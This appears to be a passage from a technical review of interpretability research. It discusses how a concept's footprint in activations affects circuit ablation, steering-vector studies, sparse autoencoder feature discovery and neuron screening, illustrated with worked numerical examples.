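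They conclude that a task has no single underlying circuit. The results show that finding one small circuit is weak evidence that the model's own computation is small, but not that the circuits are independent copies. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. The second circuit may depend on the edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the network may interfere with it. The 11 edges common to all the circuits are also unlikely to be a coincidence, since twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy.

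From these 11, Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A leave-one-out ranking would therefore put all three near the bottom. The reason the second removal matters so much is unclear, because the three edges form a single path that the first removal already breaks. The three also seemed indispensable when the researchers searched for one circuit for the whole task, but not when they split the task by name order and searched each half separately.

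Yavuz's exhaustive test gives more direct evidence at the level of neurons. It covered questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, and checked whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. Such subsets existed in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases below a cut-off that Yavuz chose after seeing some of the data, and in 4 of 13 above it. A concept can therefore appear to have several small, interchangeable circuits partly because the model's answer is easy to change. Yavuz also chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects, so the test probably left out neurons that matter only in large groups.

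## How footprint changes the result of steering

A researcher who steers a model has to choose how strongly to steer, just as one who ablates units has to choose how many to remove. Depending on how the researcher measures steering strength, a concept with a large footprint can look harder to steer than one with a small footprint, equally easy, or easier.

### Measuring the push

Suppose a layer represents two concepts, each either present or absent. For the first, the average activations with and without the concept lie 10 apart. For the second, they lie only 3 apart. Moving the activations across either gap raises the score of the matching answer by 6 logits, so the two concepts matter equally to the output. If the output changes in proportion to the push, steering gives these results:

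| Push | Wide-gap concept | Narrow-gap concept |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of length 1 | 0.6 logits | 2 logits |
| Vector of length 3 | 1.8 logits | 6 logits |
| One full mean difference | 6 logits | 6 logits |

A researcher who scales all steering vectors to the same length will conclude that the narrow-gap concept is more than three times as easy to steer as the other, but one who adds each concept's full mean difference will find the two concepts equally easy to steer.

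Steering with the full mean difference imitates a concept going from absent to present, so it better shows how much the concept's ordinary variation affects the output. But a fixed length is more useful for judging how easily a disturbance of that size could change the model's answer.

Lampinen and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on their network with an easy and a hard concept. The easy concept explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one, so its gap must have been about √10, or 3.2, times as wide. This is close to the ratio in the example.

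They used their regression to predict the activations with a concept present and with it absent, and took the difference as that concept's direction. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction on every test input. This could flip all of the network's answers about one concept without changing its answers about the other, except that extremely large multiples of the hard concept's direction also affected the easy concept. Much smaller multiples were enough to flip the answers about the hard concept.

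This follows from the example, in which the answer for an input at one of the averages changes once the push moves the input past the midpoint of the gap. That requires a push of length 5 for the wide-gap concept and 1.5 for the narrow-gap one. Lampinen and colleagues expected a push of one full difference to flip all the answers for either concept, so the contrast should disappear when pushes are measured in that unit. They tested only one small network, but they suggest that in networks generally, answers that depend on weakly represented concepts may be less robust to disturbances.

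### Variance explained and steerability

In language models, concepts with larger footprints seem easier to steer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured steerability in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. They built a steering vector from half of the questions in each set, added different multiples of it to the model's activations on the other half, and measured the difference in logits between the two answers. Steerability is the slope of this difference against the multiplier.

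They compared steerability with several properties of the activations used to build the vector. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here |μ| is the length of the mean difference, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. Across all models, data sets and layers, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the layer, so it is not due only to some layers being better for steering than others.

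SNR is a measure of footprint under another name. As before, a concept present in half of the inputs adds a quarter of its squared gap, |μ|²/4, to the total variance. The remaining variance is the average of V₊ and V₋. Therefore

variance explained = (|μ|²/4) / (|μ|²/4 + (V₊ + V₋)/2) = SNR / (SNR + 2)

An SNR of 2 means that the concept explains half of the variance, and an SNR of 0.1 means that it explains just under 5%. Bhattarai and Alhanai used one positive example for every negative one, so the formula applies to their data. It also preserves the order of the concepts, so their rank correlations between SNR and steerability, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 across the six models, hold equally for variance explained. (This is the variance within each set of questions, not over ordinary text.)

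They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each behaviour, meaning the number of dimensions needed to describe how the difference between positive and negative activations varies across questions. This predicted steerability poorly. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.39 across the models and fell to 0.07 overall when they controlled for the layer. On the personality questions, the correlation was negative in every model. So whether footprint predicts steerability depends on which kind of footprint is measured.

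### Why the two results are compatible

Bhattarai and Alhanai added multiples of the raw mean difference, without scaling their vectors to a common length. A multiplier of 1 therefore meant a push of length 10 for a concept with a gap of 10, and of length 3 for a concept with a gap of 3, which is why this study seems to contradict the experiment on the small network, where the concept that explained less variance needed the smaller push.

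In that unit, the two concepts in the example are equally steerable, because we assumed that steering by either gap adds 6 logits. This need not hold for 38 different behaviours. If every behaviour instead gained 0.6 logits per unit of length, a gap of 10 would add 6 logits and a gap of 3 only 1.8. Steerability would then increase with the length of the steering vector, so a large footprint would predict a large effect.

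Bhattarai and Alhanai report how well the squared length of the vector predicts steerability on its own, for the personality questions:

| Model | Correlation with squared length | Correlation with SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone could explain much of the relationship. It explains less in the Llama models, but the rank correlations there were 0.49 and 0.44, so a few extreme vectors may be distorting the figures. SNR also has the advantage of cancelling out differences in activation scale between layers.

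Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would test this. If a gap twice as wide has less than twice the effect on the output, concepts with wide gaps would look harder to steer in that experiment, as the easy concept did in the small network.

Bhattarai and Alhanai offer a different explanation, that a high SNR indicates the mean difference points in the right direction. They tested this on synthetic activations, where they knew the concept's true direction. Each activation combined this direction with 20 to 120 noise directions. Over 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise directions.

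The first correlation is close to a mathematical necessity. With n independent examples of each class, random error adds about (V₊ + V₋)/n to the squared length of the mean difference. The squared cosine similarity is therefore about

SNR / (SNR + 1/n)

where SNR is the value without sampling error. In this experiment n was always 400, so SNR almost completely determines the similarity. The second correlation is weaker partly because of the ranges they chose. They varied the gap ninefold, which changes its square by a factor of 81, but the number of noise directions only sixfold. That number also describes the concept's surroundings. The experiment did not vary how many units carry the concept, so it can't show whether few-unit or many-unit concepts are easier to steer.

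Still, the formula shows that a small footprint is a disadvantage, because the concept's direction takes more examples to estimate accurately. Suppose the total variance of the layer in the example is 50, so that the wide-gap concept explains 50% of it and the narrow-gap concept 4.5%. With ten examples of each class, the estimated vector has a similarity of about 0.98 to the true direction for the wide-gap concept, but only 0.70 for the narrow-gap concept. With 400 examples, both similarities exceed 0.98.

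How much errors in the estimated direction matter again depends on the unit. If the output responds linearly, random errors cancel on average, so a full mean difference still moves the narrow-gap concept by 6 logits, though the errors may also cause side effects. But if the researcher scales the vector to a length of 3, the errors make up part of that length, and the average effect falls from 6 logits to about 4.2. Imperfect recovery of the direction therefore explains weak steering better for fixed-length vectors than for the raw vectors that Bhattarai and Alhanai used.

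### Behaviours without a consistent direction

A mean difference can be short because the individual differences are small, or because they point in different directions and partly cancel. For example, the mean of two differences of length 10 at right angles to each other has length 7.1, and the mean of 250 such differences, all at right angles to one another, has length 0.6.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found signs of both causes in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of questions from the same collection as the personality questions above. For the more steerable behaviours, the individual activation differences were longer and closer in direction. Braun steered with raw mean differences too, so the same multiplier added a longer vector for these behaviours.

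Braun also divided the lengths of the individual differences by their average within each data set, and the more and less steerable behaviours then looked alike. This shows that the relative spread of the lengths is similar across behaviours. It does not show that length is unimportant, because the division gives every data set an average of 1. Braun did not steer with vectors of equal length.

The distance between the two classes along the steering direction, divided by their spread in that direction, also predicted steerability. This ratio resembles SNR but ignores variance in other directions. The narrow-gap concept in the example explains only 4.5% of the layer's variance, but if its spread along its own direction is 0.3, its classes are ten spreads apart and hardly overlap. A concept can therefore have well-separated classes and still have a small footprint, and Braun's result does not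 establish which of these two properties matters for steering.

Averages hide a lot of variation between questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that steering moved the output in the wrong direction on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the behaviours. A low average slope can therefore mean that the model barely responds, or that it responds strongly in opposite directions on different questions.

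There is also some evidence that a more consistent direction does not itself cause better steering. Braun built vectors for each behaviour with seven kinds of prompt. Adding an instruction or some worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others. The vectors for a single behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with another. Steerability therefore apparently depends on some property of the behaviour other than how closely the individual differences agree. That property could be the behaviour's footprint, or how strongly the model's answer depends on the behaviour.

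### A study that found no relationship

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, formatting habits and imitations of public figures. Another model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour. The separation between positive and negative examples predicted the average score no better than chance (correlation of −0.045).

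This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. Bas and Novak describe the separation once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between scores for the behaviour, so it is unclear what they correlated. They also use the final score as the outcome instead of the change from the unsteered model, so a model that is already agreeable will score highly on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing.

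Bas and Novak found that scores rose at first as they increased the steering multiplier, then fell as the responses became incoherent. If the vectors were raw mean differences, a behaviour with a long vector would both reach its best score and break down at lower multipliers. Averaging over many multipliers could then cancel out its early advantage. The steering was evidently too strong in many cases, since the average coherence score was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with ordinary prompting.

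They also found that adding more examples reduced the difference between positive and negative activations but improved steering, and concluded that separation is a poor predictor of steering success. Sampling error would produce the same pattern, because it adds noise that makes the vector longer, especially in small samples. With ten examples of each class, the noise increases the length of the vector for the narrow-gap concept from 3 to about 4.3. With 400, the length is only about 3.04.

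Steering scores differed most between kinds of behaviour, averaging 91 for personality traits and 51 for public figures. Prompting the same model gave 88 and 89. Bas and Novak suggest that traits have dense representations, whereas imitating Marie Curie depends on sparse factual knowledge. If so, footprint would partly explain the gap, but they did not measure how many units represented either. A simpler explanation is that one constant vector can shift the tone of every sentence but cannot supply the different facts each question requires.

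### Whether the output uses the direction

The example assumed that crossing each gap has an effect of 6 logits. In a real model, crossing a gap can have almost no effect, however wide it is.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that recognised a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Whether steering worked depended on whether the concept lined up with the directions the model uses to choose its next word.

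Billa used the logit lens to measure the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets the highest score at an intermediate layer. The logit lens takes that layer's activations and applies the matrix that normally converts the final layer's activations into a score for each word. For 24 pairs of matched categories, this share at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in probability that steering produced, across five models. When Billa tried to redirect prompts about London towards "Paris" in Gemma 2 2B, steering worked at layer 22, where the share was 20%, but not at layer 13, where it was zero.

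Some of this correlation comes from concepts whose measure and steering effect were both about zero. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. Billa also found the relationship only among closely matched concepts. When the concepts differed in the number of possible answers and the format of the prompts, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

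In two exceptions, the measure was high but steering had little effect. For whether a number is odd or even, the measure reached 27%, but steering raised the probability of the target word by only 0.3 percentage points. The steering vector did not point towards the word "odd", which ranked 13,440th among the words it promoted. For gender, the measure reached 50% and the vector did point towards "she", but the probability rose by only 1.2 points. Billa attributes this small rise to the probability already being about 40%, but that left plenty of room for an increase, so the explanation seems incomplete.

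Using probability as the outcome measure can itself affect comparisons between concepts. A gain of 6 logits over all the alternatives raises a probability of 0.1% to about 29%, one of 40% to over 99%, and one of 99% to almost 100%. Two concepts with the same effect in logits can therefore have very different effects on probability.

Billa measures how well a concept lines up with the output, which differs from footprint because a direction can have a lot of variance without affecting the output. Measuring variance explained for the same 24 pairs would show whether footprint predicts anything about steering once we account for that alignment.

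### Surface features and abstract concepts

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 concepts in three small models and found that simple, visible features of a text were the hardest to steer. An attempt counted as successful if the response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. With mean-difference vectors, success rates were 9% to 12% for surface features such as emojis or bold text, 21% to 30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question, and 20% to 27% for abstract concepts such as adopting a persona.

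Simple concepts often had larger footprints in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained. If that were also true of emojis and bold text, a large footprint would go with poor steering in Fan and colleagues' results. But they did not measure footprint, and a feature that is easy for a reader to spot may not be easy for a network to compute. Steering may also have worked better for some concepts because the vectors were added at every token, which suits a persona that affects the whole response better than a feature that belongs in a few places.

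Their success rates pool results from many steering strengths. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the output from unaffected to incoherent, while others could be steered over a broad range of strengths. A concept that steers perfectly at one strength and fails at all the others would get a low success rate, so these figures partly measure how precisely a researcher has to choose the strength.

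A multiplier means little by itself. In two of the models, vectors made from a probe's weights needed multipliers about 20 times as large as mean-difference vectors did. In the third model, probe vectors needed multipliers less than a twentieth as large as in the other two. A difference in the scale of the activations could produce this gap between models. If all of a model's activations were c times as large, the mean difference would also be c times as long, so the same multiplier would work. A probe would need weights c times smaller to give the same scores, so its vector would need a multiplier c² times as large. Activations about 4.5 times as large would therefore raise the probe vector's multiplier by a factor of 20.

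### Steering through a few neurons

Researchers can also steer a model by changing a few neurons instead of adding a vector to a whole layer. Ernst and colleagues searched the attention heads of three models for small sets of neurons that would make each model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples. Without intervention, the models got 1% to 28% of answers right on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, raised this to 86% to 98%. On many tasks in Qwen 3 8B, 4 to 32 neurons were enough.

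A concept carried by many units can give the same result, so the result doesn't show that these tasks have small footprints. Suppose 100 units carry a concept. Each rises by 1 when the concept is present, and each rise of 1 adds 0.06 logits to the output, for a total of 6. Raising just four of the units by 25 each also adds 6 logits. This change has a length of 50, compared with 10 when the concept is present, and it leaves the other 96 units unchanged.

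Ernst and colleagues allowed such exaggerated changes, trying up to 50 times the ordinary size in the version with one scaling factor for all the neurons. They also chose the neurons and strengths by their effect on the answer. This favours neurons that strongly influence the output, which may not be the ones that respond most to the task.

Some of the neurons chosen to steer towards a concept probably do not represent that concept in particular. In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards several hundred concepts in longer texts, using 256 neurons for each. They examined 150 concepts for which steering worked well, ranging from grammar to subject matter. They found 81 neurons that each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so these neurons made up at least a quarter of the average set. Ernst and colleagues suggest that they help to express concepts in general.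 The rest of each set was more specific, since related concepts tended to share more of their neurons. Counting all 256 neurons as representing one concept would therefore overstate how many are specific to it, and would also miss any neurons that represent the concept but that the search did not need.

The number of neurons that steering changes, like other unit counts, depends on where researchers count them. A matrix spreads the output of each neuron in an attention head across the residual stream, so changing one neuron can have the same effect as adding a dense steering vector to the residual stream.

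Ernst and colleagues showed that changing a few neurons is enough to make a model start a task, but they did not test whether the model needs those neurons when it performs the task normally. A researcher could test this by giving the model ten examples of the task, resetting those neurons to the values they have without examples, and checking whether the model still performs the task. If it does, other neurons must also carry the information it uses.

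## How footprint decides which concepts a search finds

Ablation, attribution and steering all start with a concept already chosen. Researchers also search networks without knowing which concepts they contain, and search thousands of neurons for the few that carry a named concept. The concepts they find depend on whether they look for variance or for individual units that respond strongly.

### Principal components and similarity analysis

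Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few directions, called components, because they can plot two or three and they hope the rest matter little.

Lampinen and colleagues tried this on a network that computes an easy concept and a hard one, where the easy concept explained far more of the variance. With only two components, the network still output the easy concept perfectly, but its outputs for the hard concept were no better than chance with fewer than four. In a plot of the first two components, the inputs form two clusters that match the easy concept, with hardly a trace of the hard one, so someone looking at the plot could easily conclude that the network computes only the easy concept.

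In networks trained on more easy concepts, the hard one appeared in later components. t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, did somewhat better when there was a single easy concept, but it also obscured the hard one once there were enough easy ones. Dropping the first components instead of the last preserved the hard concept better than the easy one. So the bias comes from keeping only the high-variance components, not from dividing the activations into components.

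The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists of distances. Suppose a network represents the wide-gap and narrow-gap concepts from the steering example, with gaps of 10 and 3, in perpendicular directions. Inputs that differ in both concepts are 10.4 apart, only slightly farther apart than inputs that differ only in the wide-gap concept, which are 10 apart.

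Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard concept looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard concepts looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier concepts that used the same inputs. A researcher looking for networks that compute the same thing would pick the wrong match in those cases.

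### Why squared error favours frequent, strong concepts

Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like PCA, favour concepts with high variance, because training penalises squared reconstruction error. An SAE may therefore miss some of the concepts that PCA leaves out, even though it can have thousands or millions of latents.

Suppose a concept is present in a share p of inputs and moves the activations a distance g when it is present. If no latent represents it, the autoencoder can do no better than always add the concept's average contribution. This leaves an average squared error of

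p(1 − p)g²

which is exactly the variance that the concept adds to the layer. A concept that is present in 1% of inputs and moves the activations by 10 costs about 1 if the autoencoder ignores it. An equally common concept that moves them by 3 costs 0.09, and one that moves them by 10 but is present in only 0.01% of inputs costs 0.01. An autoencoder with one latent to spare does best to spend it on the first.

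A larger autoencoder can make up for rarity more easily than for weakness. If training charges a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, giving a rare concept its own latent saves about p(g² − λ). This is positive for any concept with g² above λ, however rare, so the concept will get a latent eventually if the autoencoder is large enough. If g² is below λ, the concept never earns a latent at any size. (Other kinds of autoencoder allow a fixed number of active latents instead of charging for them, and there a weak concept has to compete with stronger ones on the same input.)

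Rare concepts can have an advantage over common ones if they are strong enough. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes synthetic data in which some features are present in 2% of inputs with a typical size of 1, and others in 20% with a typical size of 0.2. The common features are ten times as frequent but contribute less than half as much variance (0.008 compared with 0.02). According to the paper, the rare, strong features should dominate in autoencoders that keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs.

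In some language models, a single direction has so much of the variance that the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality barely reflects how well it reconstructs everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance along one direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. A concept responsible for 5% of the variance outside that direction would account for less than 0.01% of the total, so the score would barely change if the autoencoder missed the concept.

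Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. This suggests that in most models the dominant direction distorts the score much more than it distorts what the autoencoder learns.

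### How an autoencoder divides its latents

The ordinary autoencoders in that study used 38 to 106 latents to reconstruct the dominant direction, although one would have been enough. These were only about 1% of the latents in use. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether common features could take up so many latents that few are left for rare ones.

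They treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i is present in a share pᵢ of inputs, and the autoencoder gives it nᵢ of its N latents. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on the feature when it is present, the autoencoder minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

This assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real autoencoders violate both assumptions.

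In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off, all are equally strong, and one latent is enough for each. The best allocation of N latents then gives one to each of the N most frequent features, and a larger autoencoder also finds the next most frequent ones.

Some features, which Michaud and colleagues call feature manifolds, take a continuous range of values, such as positions around a circle. An autoencoder can cover the circle with a few latents that are each active on a wide arc, or with many that are each active on a narrow one. In their test, adding latents to a single circle kept reducing the autoencoder's loss until there were dozens of them.

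Suppose such a feature is present in 10% of inputs and its loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents it has. Adding one more latent then reduces the average loss by about 0.05/n^1.5. An on-or-off feature present in one input out of 100,000 needs only one latent, which reduces the average loss by 0.00001. The common feature will therefore get about 290 latents before the rare one gets any.

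For the general case, they assume that both frequency and loss follow power laws:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), Lᵢ(n) ∝ n^−β

A larger α means frequency drops off faster from common features to rare ones. A larger β means extra latents for the same feature stop being useful sooner. The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, if α is less than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is less than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, using ten times as many latents finds about 5.4 times as many features, and the share of latents that represent new features falls towards zero as the autoencoder grows.

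A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents, leaving few for other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million latents, in which only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, 97 million latents went to the manifold, and the autoencoder found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real autoencoders use thousands of latents to represent a single feature. The features that absorbed thousands of latents in their tests were hollow spheres, on which every point is the same distance from the centre. When they let this distance vary, as it would if a feature could be more or less intense, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. If many latents covered one manifold, we would also expect many of them to point in nearly the same direction, but they found few such latents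 in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the latents of two autoencoders by how often each was active, found that this frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α is outside the range their model covers and gives no reason to think that these autoencoders are wasting most of their latents.

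### Rare concepts in practice

Autoencoders miss rare concepts, whether or not manifolds are the cause. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes autoencoders trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the largest, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, add that the autoencoders had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. They also cite the earlier work's estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take about a billion latents.

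This is roughly what the allocation model predicts for on-or-off features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a similar result under different assumptions. In their theory, autoencoders find the most prevalent features first and keep them as they grow. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.

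This shows that larger autoencoders tend to keep what smaller ones find, but not how they use their additional latents. A larger autoencoder could keep all the old features while using most of its new latents on a manifold. A better sign is that broad features, such as a region containing several countries, sometimes disappeared as the autoencoder grew and then came back at larger sizes. The theory predicts this pattern, and it means the splitting of a broad concept into narrower ones need not be permanent.

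Which concepts are prevalent depends on the training text. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five data sets, and any two autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their features. PCA was much more sensitive to the data, with no overlap between most pairs and never more than 15%.

Chance also affects what a search finds. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained standard autoencoders several times on the same activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and paired the most similar latents across runs. On the same input, the sets of active latents from two runs overlapped by only about 40%. Ranking latents by how much damage removing them does can make the results even less repeatable. In the models with a dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second run,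 compared with about 27 of a random 50. Many of the top latents jointly reconstructed that direction, which each run does differently.

Even if an autoencoder has a latent for a rare concept, researchers may leave that latent out of their tests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether latents reliably respond to new texts that match their descriptions. It excludes latents with fewer than 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens, and those that often fail to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 35% of the latents in smaller autoencoders and 79% in the largest, which had about a million latents. Rarity accounts for only some of these exclusions, but the larger the autoencoder, the less we learn from such tests about the rare concepts it was enlarged to capture.

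### Concepts that need several latents

Researchers usually label latents one at a time, so they can overlook a concept that the autoencoder represents with several. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this on images that people had labelled with concepts such as the pattern on a bird's belly. For each concept, they looked for latents that were active on images with that label and inactive on the others. Counting the concept as present when any of up to three latents was active consistently matched the labels better than using the best single latent.

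All the autoencoders still did much worse than linear probes trained on the labels, so the image models contained information that these small sets of latents did not capture. In one type of autoencoder, matches on the bird images kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the latents became worse at responding when the researchers edited an image to change only the matched concept, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidences.

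Some concepts need several latents because of where their examples lie. In a standard autoencoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one latent can single out a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all its examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, the autoencoder needs several latents that are active together, each excluding the inputs on one side.

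Combining latents also increases the number of concepts an autoencoder could distinguish. If each concept has its own latent, 1,000 latents can distinguish at most 1,000 concepts. If each concept can use either one latent or a pair, the limit is 500,500. Zhang and colleagues prove only what an autoencoder could represent, and training may not produce such pairs. If it does, a search that examines latents one at a time would miss every concept represented only by a pair.

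### Autoencoders for a narrower domain

Muhamed and colleagues make rare concepts more common in the training data instead of training an ever larger autoencoder. They start with a small sample from a domain, retrieve similar passages from a large general collection, and continue training an existing autoencoder on those passages. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. To check the result, they listed the ten words that each latent promotes most. Words that are rare in physics papers appeared on these lists more often than when they continued training on the general collection instead.

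They also tried a loss that gives more weight to inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly:

tilted loss = (1/t) log(average of e^(tL))

Here L is the ordinary loss on one input and t sets how much the worst inputs count. For two inputs with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 2 is 2.66. As t grows, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss.

Retrieval and the tilted loss both help find rare concepts more than weak ones. Retrieval increases p, the share of inputs that contain the concept, but doesn't change g, how far the concept moves the activations. The tilted loss probably won't help find a weak concept either, because the concept adds little to the loss even on inputs that contain it.

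The best-known result for specialised autoencoders is less relevant to rare concepts because it involves gender, which is a common concept in biographies. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Using specialised autoencoders to remove information about gender from the classifier improved accuracy for the group with the worst results by 12.5%. This shows that specialising an autoencoder can be useful, but not that it finds concepts that a general one misses. Specialising also requires some examples to start from, so the researcher already has to know roughly what to look for.

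### Screening neurons one at a time

Researchers who have labelled examples can search the neurons directly. They compare each neuron's average activation on examples with and without the concept, and keep the neurons whose difference is too large to be due to chance. This method favours concepts that a few neurons represent strongly.

Suppose each neuron's activations have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher has 100 examples of each class. The difference between a neuron's average activations in the two classes has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. One concept raises the activations of 4 neurons by 1.0, which gives each neuron a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 7.1. Another concept raises the activations of 100 neurons by 0.2, which gives each a z-score of only about 1.4.

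When a researcher tests 147,456 neurons, as many as Wilam measured in OpenCoder, some will score highly by chance. To keep the probability of any false discovery below 5%, the researcher has to set the threshold at about 5.1. Each neuron that carries the four-neuron concept then has about a 98% chance of passing, but the chance of finding even one neuron that carries the hundred-neuron concept is about 1%.

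A looser threshold does not help much. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects an autoencoder's latents by limiting the expected share of false discoveries instead of trying to avoid them all. If that share had to stay below 5% here, the search would almost certainly still find none of the hundred carriers. If the researcher kept the top 5% of neurons instead, the set would contain about 40 carriers and more than 7,300 neurons unrelated to the concept.

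The two concepts are equally easy to detect if we know which neurons to combine. The squared distance between present and absent is 4 for both, since 4 × 1.0² = 100 × 0.2² = 4. Along the right direction, the classes are two standard deviations apart, so a probe using that direction would classify 84% of new examples correctly for either concept. A probe restricted to four neurons would still reach 84% for the first concept, but only about 58% for the second.

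With 100 examples of each class, the mean difference over all 147,456 neurons would be a poor estimate of either concept's true direction. Because of noise, its cosine similarity to that direction would be only about 0.04. Screening solves this for the four-neuron concept, since the researcher can discard all the other neurons and train a probe on the four that pass. It doesn't help with the hundred-neuron concept, because none of that concept's neurons pass.

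More examples would solve the problem. If m neurons share a squared distance of 4 equally, their typical z-score reaches 5.1 with about 13m examples of each class. That is 52 per class for the four-neuron concept and 1,300 for the hundred-neuron one. For a typical construct, 56 of Wilam's 720 prompts gave a profile whose cosine similarity to the full one was 0.99. But strong responses dominate that similarity, so it can stabilize with far fewer prompts than a researcher would need to identify the weak carriers.

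It is hard to estimate how many concepts neuron screening misses in a real model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared a random sample of latents from a million-latent autoencoder with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. This could mean that many neurons share each concept, or that one neuron responds to many concepts. For example, a neuron that responds equally strongly to ten unrelated, equally common concepts has a correlation of only about 0.32 with each. Screening could still find such a neuron by comparing examples with and without one of those concepts.

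A third concept, which raises 10,000 neurons by 0.1, shows how different searches can reach opposite results. The table gives the variance each concept adds when it is present in half of the inputs.

| Concept | z-score of each carrier | Variance added | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neurons raised by 1.0 | 7.1 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 neurons raised by 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 84% |
| 10,000 neurons raised by 0.1 | 0.7 | 25 | over 99.9% |

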